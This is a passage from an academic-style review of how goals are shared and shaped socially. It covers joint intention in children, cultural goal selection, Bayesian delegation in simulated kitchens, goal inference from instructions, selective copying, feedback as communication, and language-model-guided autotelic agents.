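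Adopting goals from similar people is sometimes sensible. If two people like the same films, a hobby that suits one of them will probably suit the other. But T-shirt colour is almost no guide to a person's tastes, so its effect suggests that people adopt goals partly to belong. A full account would also have to include ability, since a goal that suits a strong swimmer may be dangerous for a weak one. Molinaro and Collins note that nobody has yet specified how people adjust the goals they adopt from others to their own abilities.

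### Having a goal together

Two people can have the same goal without sharing it. Two strangers may set out for the top of a mountain by the same path on the same morning, but if one turns back, the other has no cause for complaint. If two friends set out to climb it together, each expects the other to wait, to help, and to explain if they want to give up.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello calls what the friends have a *joint intention*. Each intends that they reach the top together, and both know that they both intend this. They may take different roles, such as reading the map and carrying the rope, and each is ready to help with the other's role. Tomasello regards the ability to form joint intentions as distinctively human and as a foundation of human culture.

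In 2006, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Michael Tomasello looked for signs of shared goals in children aged 18 to 24 months and in three young chimpanzees. Each child and chimpanzee did four cooperative activities with a human adult, who stopped participating at a set moment. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to join in again, for example by gesturing, but none of the chimpanzees did. The researchers suggested that the children were trying to restore a shared goal.

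The children might instead have treated the adult as a tool that had stopped working. To test this, Warneken, Maria Gräfenhain and Tomasello later used games that children of 21 and 27 months either could or could not physically play without the adult. The children encouraged the adult equally often in both cases, and more often when the adult was unable to continue than when the adult was unwilling. They are therefore unlikely to have seen the adult as a mere tool. They may still have wanted company more than they wanted to honour a commitment, since a game is often more fun with two players.

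Tomasello and others hold that acting together helps children learn to understand minds. In 2012 the philosopher Stephen Butterfill argued that joint action could not play this role if it required shared intention as Michael Bratman describes it. On Bratman's account, the leading one in philosophy, each partner must have intentions about the other's intentions, and a child who can do that already understands minds quite well. Butterfill proposes a simpler notion, in which two agents share a goal if each acts towards it, expects the other to do so too, and expects the outcome to result from both their efforts. A toddler could meet these conditions without thinking about anyone's intentions.

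Butterfill's version explains coordination well but not the friends' sense that they owe each other something. The two strangers could meet its conditions by helping each other over a stream, and either could still leave without a word. His version may therefore better describe what toddlers do, with commitment developing later.

It is also unclear where a joint goal is represented. Amir and colleagues suggest that its representation may extend beyond any single brain. On Tomasello's account, each partner has a goal with "we" in its content, so the joint goal needs no representation outside their heads. But if two friends are climbing together, and one knows the route while the other knows when the last bus leaves, neither represents everything that guides the climb.

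### The goals a culture offers

Most theories of cultural evolution are about how people learn better ways to reach their goals, such as how to build a faster canoe, and less about why people want to race canoes. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Goals* (2026) addresses this gap with the idea of *cultural autotelic agents*. Like the autotelic agents described earlier, they come up with their own goals and choose among them, but their culture shapes how they do both, and their actions change the culture in turn.

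In this framework, culture shapes how people generate, anticipate and select goals. For example, a teenage skateboarder can think of a new trick by combining two that other skaters already do. Videos of similar tricks help the teenager anticipate what it would take to land the new one and how that would feel. The admiration of other skaters makes the trick more attractive than an equally difficult feat that nobody has heard of. If the teenager lands it, others can build on it.

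The framework treats intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, as an important cause of open-ended cultural change. This motivation keeps people at pursuits with no practical use, draws them towards more complex goals, and keeps different people interested in different things. If everyone chose only goals with an obvious benefit, nobody would have developed skateboarding far enough for it to become a profession. Some artificial agents are guided by learning progress, which leads them to the goals they are getting better at. Learning progress would also lead people towards more complex goals, because a skill stops being interesting once a person has mastered it.

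The anthropologist Manvir Singh offers a competitor to this framework, *subjective selection*, to explain why distant societies develop similar practices, such as lullabies and hero stories. On his account, people keep whatever seems to them to serve their goals, so if those goals are much the same everywhere, similar practices will result. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems* objects that people also learn goals from one another, and that solving one problem creates others. Cars, for example, solved transport problems but gave people the new goal of finding parking. The paper also argues that people need language to coordinate on shared practical goals. This is plausible for a goal like building a bridge, though the toddlers who gestured to their partners managed simpler goals with few words.

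Both accounts can be right about different goals. Every society has babies who need to sleep, so a common goal may well explain lullabies, but it could not explain why only some societies skateboard.

### Learning how much there is to do

A culture can also teach people that there are goals they have not yet discovered. Uchiyama calls the number of such hidden goals in an environment its *teleological depth*. A workshop has far more of it than a bare room, but a newcomer who has never seen anyone use the tools cannot know this.

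Uchiyama argues that it matters because exploring is risky. The human body has about 600 muscles and 350 joints, and the brain simplifies control by moving many muscles together in fixed patterns. This makes movement efficient but limits what a person discovers by trying things out. Loosening the patterns is worthwhile only if there is a lot to find, and testing that by trial and error could be fatal. Disasters have a severe effect in evolution because reproductive success multiplies over time. A lineage that doubles in two seasons and dies out in the third leaves no descendants, however high its average growth.

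Other people's behaviour offers a safer clue. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the postal service sees a woman push a piece of paper into a metal box and walk away content. None of the goals the observer knows about explains this. The observer could conclude that the woman has strange beliefs, or that the box does something unfamiliar. Uchiyama calls the second kind of inference *theory of environment*, by analogy with *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want. The proposal places it beside three more familiar ways of interpreting an action:

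| | Within the goals the observer knows | Beyond the goals the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action at face value | *Goal attribution*: she reaches for the bear because she wants it | *Imitation*: the unexplained movement becomes something to copy |
| Imagines unseen possibilities | *Theory of mind*: she opens the empty cupboard because she thinks the biscuits are there | *Theory of environment*: the box must have a use that the observer does not know |

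This fills a gap in inverse planning, which can only pick from the goals it starts with. But the proposal includes no experiment, and it leaves open when an observer should give up on familiar explanations. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a low enough β makes almost any action possible, so the observer can always conclude that the woman is behaving erratically. A reasonable observer would probably look for new uses of the box only after several apparently sensible people had done the same thing.

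The argument from risk also seems too strong. Children explore a lot while adults keep them away from serious danger, so they can learn much about their surroundings by trial and error without risking their lives. A more modest proposal would be that people use social cues to judge where exploration is worth the effort. Researchers could test this by showing people someone performing a puzzling action on one of two unfamiliar devices. If Uchiyama is right, the observers should try a wider variety of actions on that device, whereas imitation alone would lead them to repeat the one they saw.

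### Are goals only in the head?

In the accounts described so far, society influences people's goals from outside, but each goal is still a state of someone's mind. Researchers who draw on *cognitive ethnography*, the close study of how people think and work in everyday settings, question this. They argue that goals emerge from people's interactions with each other and their surroundings, and that treating goals merely as inner states leaves out much of what determines them.

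*Beyond Single-Mindedness* (Dingemanse, 2023) places this work among several approaches that start from interaction. One of its founders, Edwin Hutchins, studied navigation on a naval ship, where different crew members took bearings, passed them on and plotted them on a chart. The goal of the whole arrangement was to fix the ship's position, and each person's task made sense only as part of it. A second approach, Lucy Suchman's work on *situated action*, treats a plan as a resource that people draw on as they respond to circumstances, not as a program they carry out.

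People can also form goals together in conversation. Dingemanse notes that every few turns, people prompt each other to revise or clarify what they have said, which is too often for this to be only a way of fixing breakdowns. Suppose someone doing repairs asks for "something to hold this", a helper answers "A clamp, or just tape?", and the first speaker chooses the clamp. The first speaker may not have had either in mind before the question. If so, the helper helped to form the goal rather than discovering one that already existed.

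This is a problem for inverse planning, in which the observer infers a definite goal that the agent already has. If the helper's question partly creates the goal, there is no definite goal to infer beforehand. It would not help to treat the speaker's vague goal as a range of possibilities, as with the student who wants to do well in school, because what the speaker comes to want depends on what the helper offers.

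The example does not show that the finished goal lies outside the speaker's head. If the helper goes to fetch a clamp and does not return, the speaker can look for one alone, so something in the speaker represents the clamp and guides the search. The interaction explains how the goal arose and why it was for a clamp, while an inner state explains why it lasts. Hutchins's crew is a harder case because the ability to act on the goal belonged to the team. If one sailor leaves, the others may be unable to work out the ship's position even though they all still want to.

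## What must a learning agent represent about goals when others are around?

A mouse alone in a maze can rely on the maze staying the same while it learns. If another learner is present, the result of the mouse's action also depends on what the other learner does. What the other learner does depends on its goal, and both its goal and its skills can change.

Suppose two cooks have to chop a tomato and a lettuce. Each picks a vegetable without consulting the other, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. The first cook keeps a running score for each choice, like the model-free learner described earlier. If the second cook picks the tomato 80% of the time, the first cook's scores approach 0.8 for the lettuce and 0.2 for the tomato. Then the second cook starts picking the lettuce every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first cook has to fail 14 times before the score for the lettuce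 drops below 0.2. A cook who saw the other walking towards the lettuce could switch at once. If both cooks learn only from their scores, they may switch at the same time and pick the same vegetable again.

Researchers describe such problems as *multi-agent Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions. When the agents cooperate, they all receive the same reward. Each agent can see the state but not the other agents' policies, so it has to predict their next actions from their behaviour.

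### Dividing the work in a kitchen

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in simulated kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. To make a dish such as a salad, two or three agents must chop the ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the plate within 100 time steps. The agents all move at the same time, can each carry only one object at a time and cannot communicate.

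One type of agent, Greedy, picks the subtask it can finish fastest and ignores what its partner is working on. Two Greedy agents near the tomato may both go for it, although one of them could have fetched the lettuce. They do even worse if a counter divides the kitchen, with the tomatoes on one side and the knife on the other. Neither can make the dish alone, but an agent that considers only its own work has no reason to leave a tomato on the counter for the other.

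Wang and colleagues' alternative, *Bayesian delegation*, uses inverse planning to work out who is doing what:

1. The agent lists every way of allocating the agents to subtasks. Two agents and two subtasks give four allocations, including two in which both agents work on the same subtask.
2. It gives each allocation a starting probability. This is zero if a subtask cannot begin yet, and higher for subtasks that would take less time.
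3. After each time step, it updates the probabilities according to how well each allocation explains everyone's moves.
4. It picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part. If its partner has a different subtask, it predicts the partner's movements and plans around them. If they share a subtask, it imagines a single planner controlling them both and carries out its own share of the plan.

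The update in step 3 follows Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | moves) ∝ P(allocation) × Π exp(βQ)

The product runs over all the agents and time steps, and Q measures how useful a move was for the subtask that the allocation gives that agent. Suppose each cook steps towards its own vegetable with probability 0.8 and towards the other one with probability 0.2. The first cook then steps towards the tomato and the second towards the lettuce:

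| First cook's subtask | Second cook's subtask | Probability before | Probability of these moves | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Lettuce | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Lettuce | Tomato | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tomato | Tomato | 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Lettuce | Lettuce | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.10 |

The agent uses only evidence that a bystander could see, so it infers its own subtask the same way it infers its partner's and ignores what it intended to do a moment ago. This helps the agents agree, because they all reason from the same evidence. The result resembles a joint intention in that it covers what "we" are doing, but it lacks the commitment, since an agent drops its part as soon as another allocation of subtasks looks more probable.

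Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian delegation with four simpler agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. In this test, every agent in a team was of the same type.

| Agent | What it lacks | Average steps, two agents | Average steps, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | – | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Fixed Beliefs | Learning from others' moves | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Uniform Priors | Higher starting probabilities for quick subtasks | 50.4 | 56.8 |
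| Divide and Conquer | Shared subtasks | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Greedy | Any account of others' subtasks | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Pairs of Greedy agents completed 57% of the subtasks on average, compared with 98% for Bayesian delegation. Being able to consider working together on one subtask helped most, and learning from the partner's moves accounted for less of the difference. Fixed Beliefs agents never learn from anyone's moves, yet pairs of them were only about two steps slower than pairs using Bayesian delegation. Learning from others' moves mattered more with three agents, and with recipes that the agents could complete in several orders.

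The same is true of agents paired with a different type of partner. A Greedy agent needed 71.1 steps with another Greedy agent, 63.3 with a Fixed Beliefs agent and 58.9 with a Bayesian delegation agent. So a partner that considers shared subtasks saves about eight steps, and one that also learns from the Greedy agent's moves saves about four more.

People seem to make similar inferences. When 45 people watched short scenes from these kitchens and judged who was doing what, their answers matched Bayesian delegation more closely than they matched any of the simpler agents. A similar ability has helped artificial agents, but only where a designer had listed the subtasks in advance. The number of possible allocations also grows quickly, with five agents and four subtasks giving 4⁵ = 1,024. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need norms, conventions or hierarchies instead.

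### Combining words and actions

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) extends inverse planning to teams that can talk, unlike the agents in these kitchens. In its game, a human player and a robot assistant try to collect one of four coloured gems, and the human may begin by giving the robot an instruction. An observer must infer which gem they want.

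The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan. It assumes that the human mentions the steps the robot has to carry out, such as unlocking a door. A language model, GPT-3, estimates how likely someone would be to express those steps in the words the human used. The probability of each goal is then

P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan) × P(actions | plan)

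where "plan" means the best plan for that goal. In one example, the human can reach the green gem without help, the red gem is closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closest to a blue door. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The green gem is now unlikely, because the human would not have needed to ask for anything, and so is the red one, because the human would have asked for the other door. The players' movements later show whether they want the yellow gem or the blue one.

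Ying and colleagues showed such episodes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. Before anyone had moved, people who saw the instructions gave the correct gem an average probability of 51%, compared with 23% for those who did not. By the end, both groups gave it more than 90%. The correlation between the model's answers and people's was 0.97 with instructions and 0.93 without. When the model did not use the instructions, its correlation with the people who had seen them fell to 0.87.

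These results concern an outside observer, so they do not show that the method makes a robot more helpful. Ying and colleagues proposed using it in an assistant but did not test this, and a 2024 follow-up by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others applied the approach to one. The model also does not explain why the human speaks at all, since it assumes that the robot already shares the plan. Ying and colleagues accept that this is odd but defend it as a useful simplification. An assistant that does not know the goal could still infer what "we" want from what "we" have said and done.

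### Deciding whom to copy

Other agents' goals can matter even to an agent that is not part of a team. If another agent has already found what the first is looking for, the first can follow it instead of searching. But an agent usually can't see others' rewards, and if it copies them indiscriminately, it also copies their mistakes.

Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable*, studied this in an online game. Players searched for an invisible circle that drifted around the screen, and they earned points while inside it. Each player could see where the others were but not whether the others were earning points.

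Players who find the circle tend to stop, so stopping is evidence of success. Suppose a given player has a 10% chance of being in the circle, and players stop 85% of the time when they are inside it and 2% of the time when they are not. The probability that a player who has stopped is in the circle is then

0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

If players outside the circle stopped 10% of the time, the probability would be only 0.49.

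The researchers first simulated groups of agents. An agent on its own earned points about 15% of the time. Agents that copied a random member of the group, or drifted towards its centre, stayed below 20% in groups of up to six. When agents copied only those they inferred to be earning points, they passed 20% in groups of three. The researchers then tested 682 people, who earned points 17% of the time when alone and 23% in groups of six. This was a bigger improvement than random copying or drifting towards the centre could produce.

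In a second experiment, 28 people played alongside programmed characters. The people tended to copy characters that had stopped, but only when they were not earning points themselves. A third experiment changed the controls so that successful players spun in place instead of stopping. Larger groups still did better, though their advantage seemed smaller when scores were noisy. In the noisy version, people settled for lower scores, so spinning was weaker evidence of success.

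Selective copying therefore helps simulated agents, but it may not require them to reason about anyone's mind. In the first game, the rule "copy players who stop" would work just as well. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the players were new to the game and that success looks different in other games, so people must have some way of knowing which behaviour to copy. They might rely on an understanding of how people act when they find a reward, or they might notice what they themselves do when they are earning.

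Everyone in that game had the same goal. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, designed a treasure hunt in which goals could differ. The player has to reach a particular chest and may first need an amulet from one of several wizards, but doesn't know which one has it. A second character knows where everything is but may want a different chest. At each step, the player can either watch this expert move, for a small penalty, or make a move, for a larger one.

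In this model, the player watches the expert only if it expects watching to reduce its total penalty. Suppose the player would have to watch for four steps, with a penalty of 1 per step, and would avoid a penalty of 10 if the expert needs the same amulet. If there is a 50% chance of this, the expected reduction is 5, which is more than the penalty of 4 for watching, so the player should watch. If the expert were further away and the player had to watch for eight steps, the penalty would be 8 and the player would do better to explore alone.

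Across 54 versions of the game, this model spent an average of 76.7 points, close to the 77.4 that people spent. An agent that always assumed the expert shared its goal spent 83.7, so inferring the expert's goal reduced the points spent by about 8%. An agent that inferred the goal but did not compare watching with exploring alone spent 78.9. The human strategy also helps an artificial agent in this game, but the expert always knew where everything was, so the study did not test whether the model can tell who is worth watching.

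### What praise and punishment mean

Other people may also try to teach an agent, for example by rewarding and punishing it. Standard reinforcement learning treats this feedback as a reward to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, tested whether people give feedback that suits such a learner.

Participants had to teach a simulated dog to walk home without entering the garden. The dog started in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, and the house was in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden.

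Suppose the owner gives 1 point for each correct step and takes 1 away for each wrong one. Walking straight home takes four correct steps, which are worth 3.44 with a discount factor of 0.9. The dog could instead take two steps up the path and one to the right, then go down through the garden and back to the start. If the owner also rewards it for leaving the garden, the six steps earn

+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1

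The dog gains 2 points per lap and can keep circling forever. With discounting, endless laps are worth 4.09, so a dog that maximised its rewards would never go home. This is the same kind of loop as the marathon runner's, and potential-based shaping would remove it.

In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by different dogs on a scale from an electric shock to a treat, and 36 of them gave feedback containing at least one profitable loop. For loops that went through the garden, Ho and colleagues asked the participants which combinations of reward and punishment a dog would welcome, rather than assuming that a treat outweighs a scolding. The results were much the same when the scale included only physical rewards and punishments, or only praise and scolding.

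The second set of experiments tested whether participants would correct the problem if they taught one dog for longer. The dog improved over several days and then walked the full loop. After two days of perfect behaviour, people still gave it a net reward for the loop, averaging 0.67. After seven perfect days, the average had fallen to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, but people still rewarded correct steps along the way.

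In a third set of experiments, participants taught programs that learned from their feedback. From all three sets, Ho and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments to communicate which actions are right. Participants may also have assumed that a dog wants to go home anyway, in which case the loops would be less of a problem. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* supports the communicative account. It reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

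These findings contradict the assumption that human feedback is a quantity to maximise. A learner could instead treat the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(target behaviour) × Π P(feedback | action, target behaviour)

When the teacher praises the dog for a step up the path, the dog has more reason to think the teacher wants it to take that step. The dog gains nothing by walking in circles for more praise, because this kind of learner isn't trying to collect praise.

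To interpret the feedback correctly, the learner still has to infer the teacher's style as well as the teacher's goal. Of the 39 participants in the first experiment, 15 broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. A learner that took every reward to mean "this is the right move" would wrongly conclude that the second group wanted it to walk backwards.

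Feedback also depends on what the teacher expects of the learner. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a study in which people rewarded a beginner for a moderately good action, but gave an expert little or no reward for the same action, or even punished it. This fits the idea that people reward an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour in that state. If an action is worth 0.6, its advantage is 0.3 for a beginner whose usual behaviour is worth 0.3, but −0.2 for an expert whose usual behaviour is worth 0.8.

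An algorithm called COACH interprets feedback in this way, and researchers have used it successfully to train neural networks, so this finding about people has already helped artificial agents. COACH corrects a mistaken assumption about what the feedback measures, but it does not represent the teacher's goal.

Ho and Griffiths also describe an experiment on teaching by example. Some people did a task, while others did it knowing that an observer would try to learn from them. Programs that used inverse reinforcement learning recovered the rewards more accurately from the second group. The programs did not have to recognise that these people wanted to communicate in order to benefit from it.

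### Getting goals from language and culture

People give each other new goals, as well as feedback on how well they are pursuing the goals they have. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first receive guidance from others and later learn to guide themselves, often by talking to themselves. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, propose building *Vygotskian autotelic agents*, which would similarly learn from what people tell them, then generate their own descriptions, plans and goals in language.

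A program called IMAGINE explores a simulated playground while a simulated tutor describes some of what it does, for example "you grasped a red rose". IMAGINE adopts these descriptions as goals, so the tutor influences its goals by choosing what to describe. The program then learns to recognise when it has achieved each goal. It also invents goals by swapping words that appear in similar sentences. These invented goals lead it to explore more widely, and practising them helps it to follow instructions that combine familiar words in new ways.

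*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) discusses how a tutor could guide such an agent more directly. It describes GANGSTR, a program that learns to stack blocks. The tutor tracks which arrangements GANGSTR has discovered. It first suggests one at the edge of what GANGSTR knows and, if GANGSTR succeeds, suggests a new one that requires moving one more block. GANGSTR remembers both and can practise them later on its own.

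The researchers varied how many practice sessions had goals chosen by the tutor, from none to all, and found that a moderate share worked best. This agrees with the view in education research that children learn better from guided play than from free play or direct instruction. But the tutor was a program with a complete map of the possible arrangements, and GANGSTR always accepted its suggestions at once. According to Sigaud and colleagues, a more realistic agent would have to weigh the tutor's goals against its own. They also note that, unlike children, neither IMAGINE nor GANGSTR can recognise when someone is trying to teach it.

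Real people are too slow to describe everything an agent does over thousands of attempts. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, therefore used a language model, GPT-3.5, as a rough substitute for human culture. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a simulated kitchen by reading and writing text. The language model has three jobs:

- After each attempt, it describes up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was pursuing them. This is a form of hindsight relabelling.
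- It proposes harder goals and breaks each one down into goals that the agent has already mastered.
- It judges whether the agent has achieved a goal.

In 10,000 attempts, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals, such as slicing a potato and wasting food. The researchers also listed 69 goals a person might have in this kitchen, without showing the list to the agent. By the end, LMA3 had found ways to achieve about 98% of them, though it had not always described them as the list did.

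The number of goals overstates their variety, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count separately. The proposals for harder goals mostly involved preparing some kind of meal. They increased the diversity of goals only slightly and made no difference to the final result on the 69 goals. Giving the language model 11 more imaginative examples of how to describe an attempt clearly increased diversity. The kitchen was identical every time, so the agent could simply store the sequence of actions that had worked for each goal.

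The language model's mistakes cause a further problem. When the researchers checked 100 attempts, it had missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes. Suppose the agent succeeds at a hard goal in 10% of its attempts. In every 100 attempts, the model would correctly recognise about 9 successes and report about 8 that never happened. Almost half of the reported successes would be false, and the agent might stop practising a skill it had not learned. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and would probably make fewer mistakes, but false reports will still matter most for goals the agent rarely achieves.

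Using a language model as a stand-in for culture also assumes that it rates the same goals as worthwhile as people do. Molinaro, August and colleagues found that language models choose goals differently from people, which gives some reason to doubt this. Culture can be limiting even when a model represents it accurately. Colas and colleagues give the example of the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, which held back astronomy for a long time. They suggest that agents should test what they learn from a language model and be able to revise it.

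Language has already helped artificial agents find and combine goals. The larger Vygotskian proposal, in which an agent develops something like inner speech and contributes new goals to a shared culture, is still mostly untested.

### Could training alone be enough?

Most of these systems contain an explicit model of what someone else wants or is doing. Designers can instead train agents together until they coordinate, a method called *self-play*. If two neural networks are trained on a cooking task together millions of times and share a reward, each can learn to respond to the other's movements. Neither needs a list of allocations or a separate estimate of its partner's goal, and the designer doesn't have to define the subtasks in advance.

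Wang and colleagues' results do not rule this out. They compared Bayesian delegation with simplified versions of itself, not with agents trained by self-play. They reported that two standard learning methods never learned a full recipe from scratch, but that was with the computing power they had in 2020. And since Fixed Beliefs did nearly as well as Bayesian delegation with two agents, a pair can coordinate quite well without learning anything from each other's moves.

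The main weakness of self-play is that agents may come to depend on arbitrary habits. For example, two cooks who keep meeting in a narrow kitchen can learn to pass each other on the left or on the right, and either habit works. But a cook who has learned to pass on the left will bump into one who has learned to pass on the right. If a task involves three such choices and each pair settles them at random, two cooks from different pairs have a one in eight chance of agreeing on all three.

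Training with many different partners should reduce this problem, because no single habit would work with all of them. The agent would have to work out what kind of partner it has from that partner's first few moves. If partners also differed in their goals, it would need information about those goals too. Training might therefore produce a model of other agents' goals without anyone designing one.

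Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to represent other agents' goals. Ho and Griffiths describe a network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict the behaviour of many simulated agents. The researchers did not build in the assumption that agents have goals or act rationally, but the network's predictions came to reflect the agents' goals and, to some extent, their false beliefs. A later study found that standard networks had trouble distinguishing what is true from what someone believes. Both studies predate current language models, so this weakness may no longer apply.

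Agents built on language models may not need such training. They have learned from text how people usually divide the work in a kitchen, and they can ask a new partner what it is doing. But good teamwork alone would not show whether they represent the partner's goal or just follow common routines. Researchers could test this by having the partner change its goal, unannounced, halfway through an unusual task. An agent that tracks the partner's goal should adjust within a few moves, while one that only follows routines should carry on as before. Researchers could then try to edit the partner's goal in the network's activity without changing the network's map of the kitchen, as suggested earlier for an agent's own goal.
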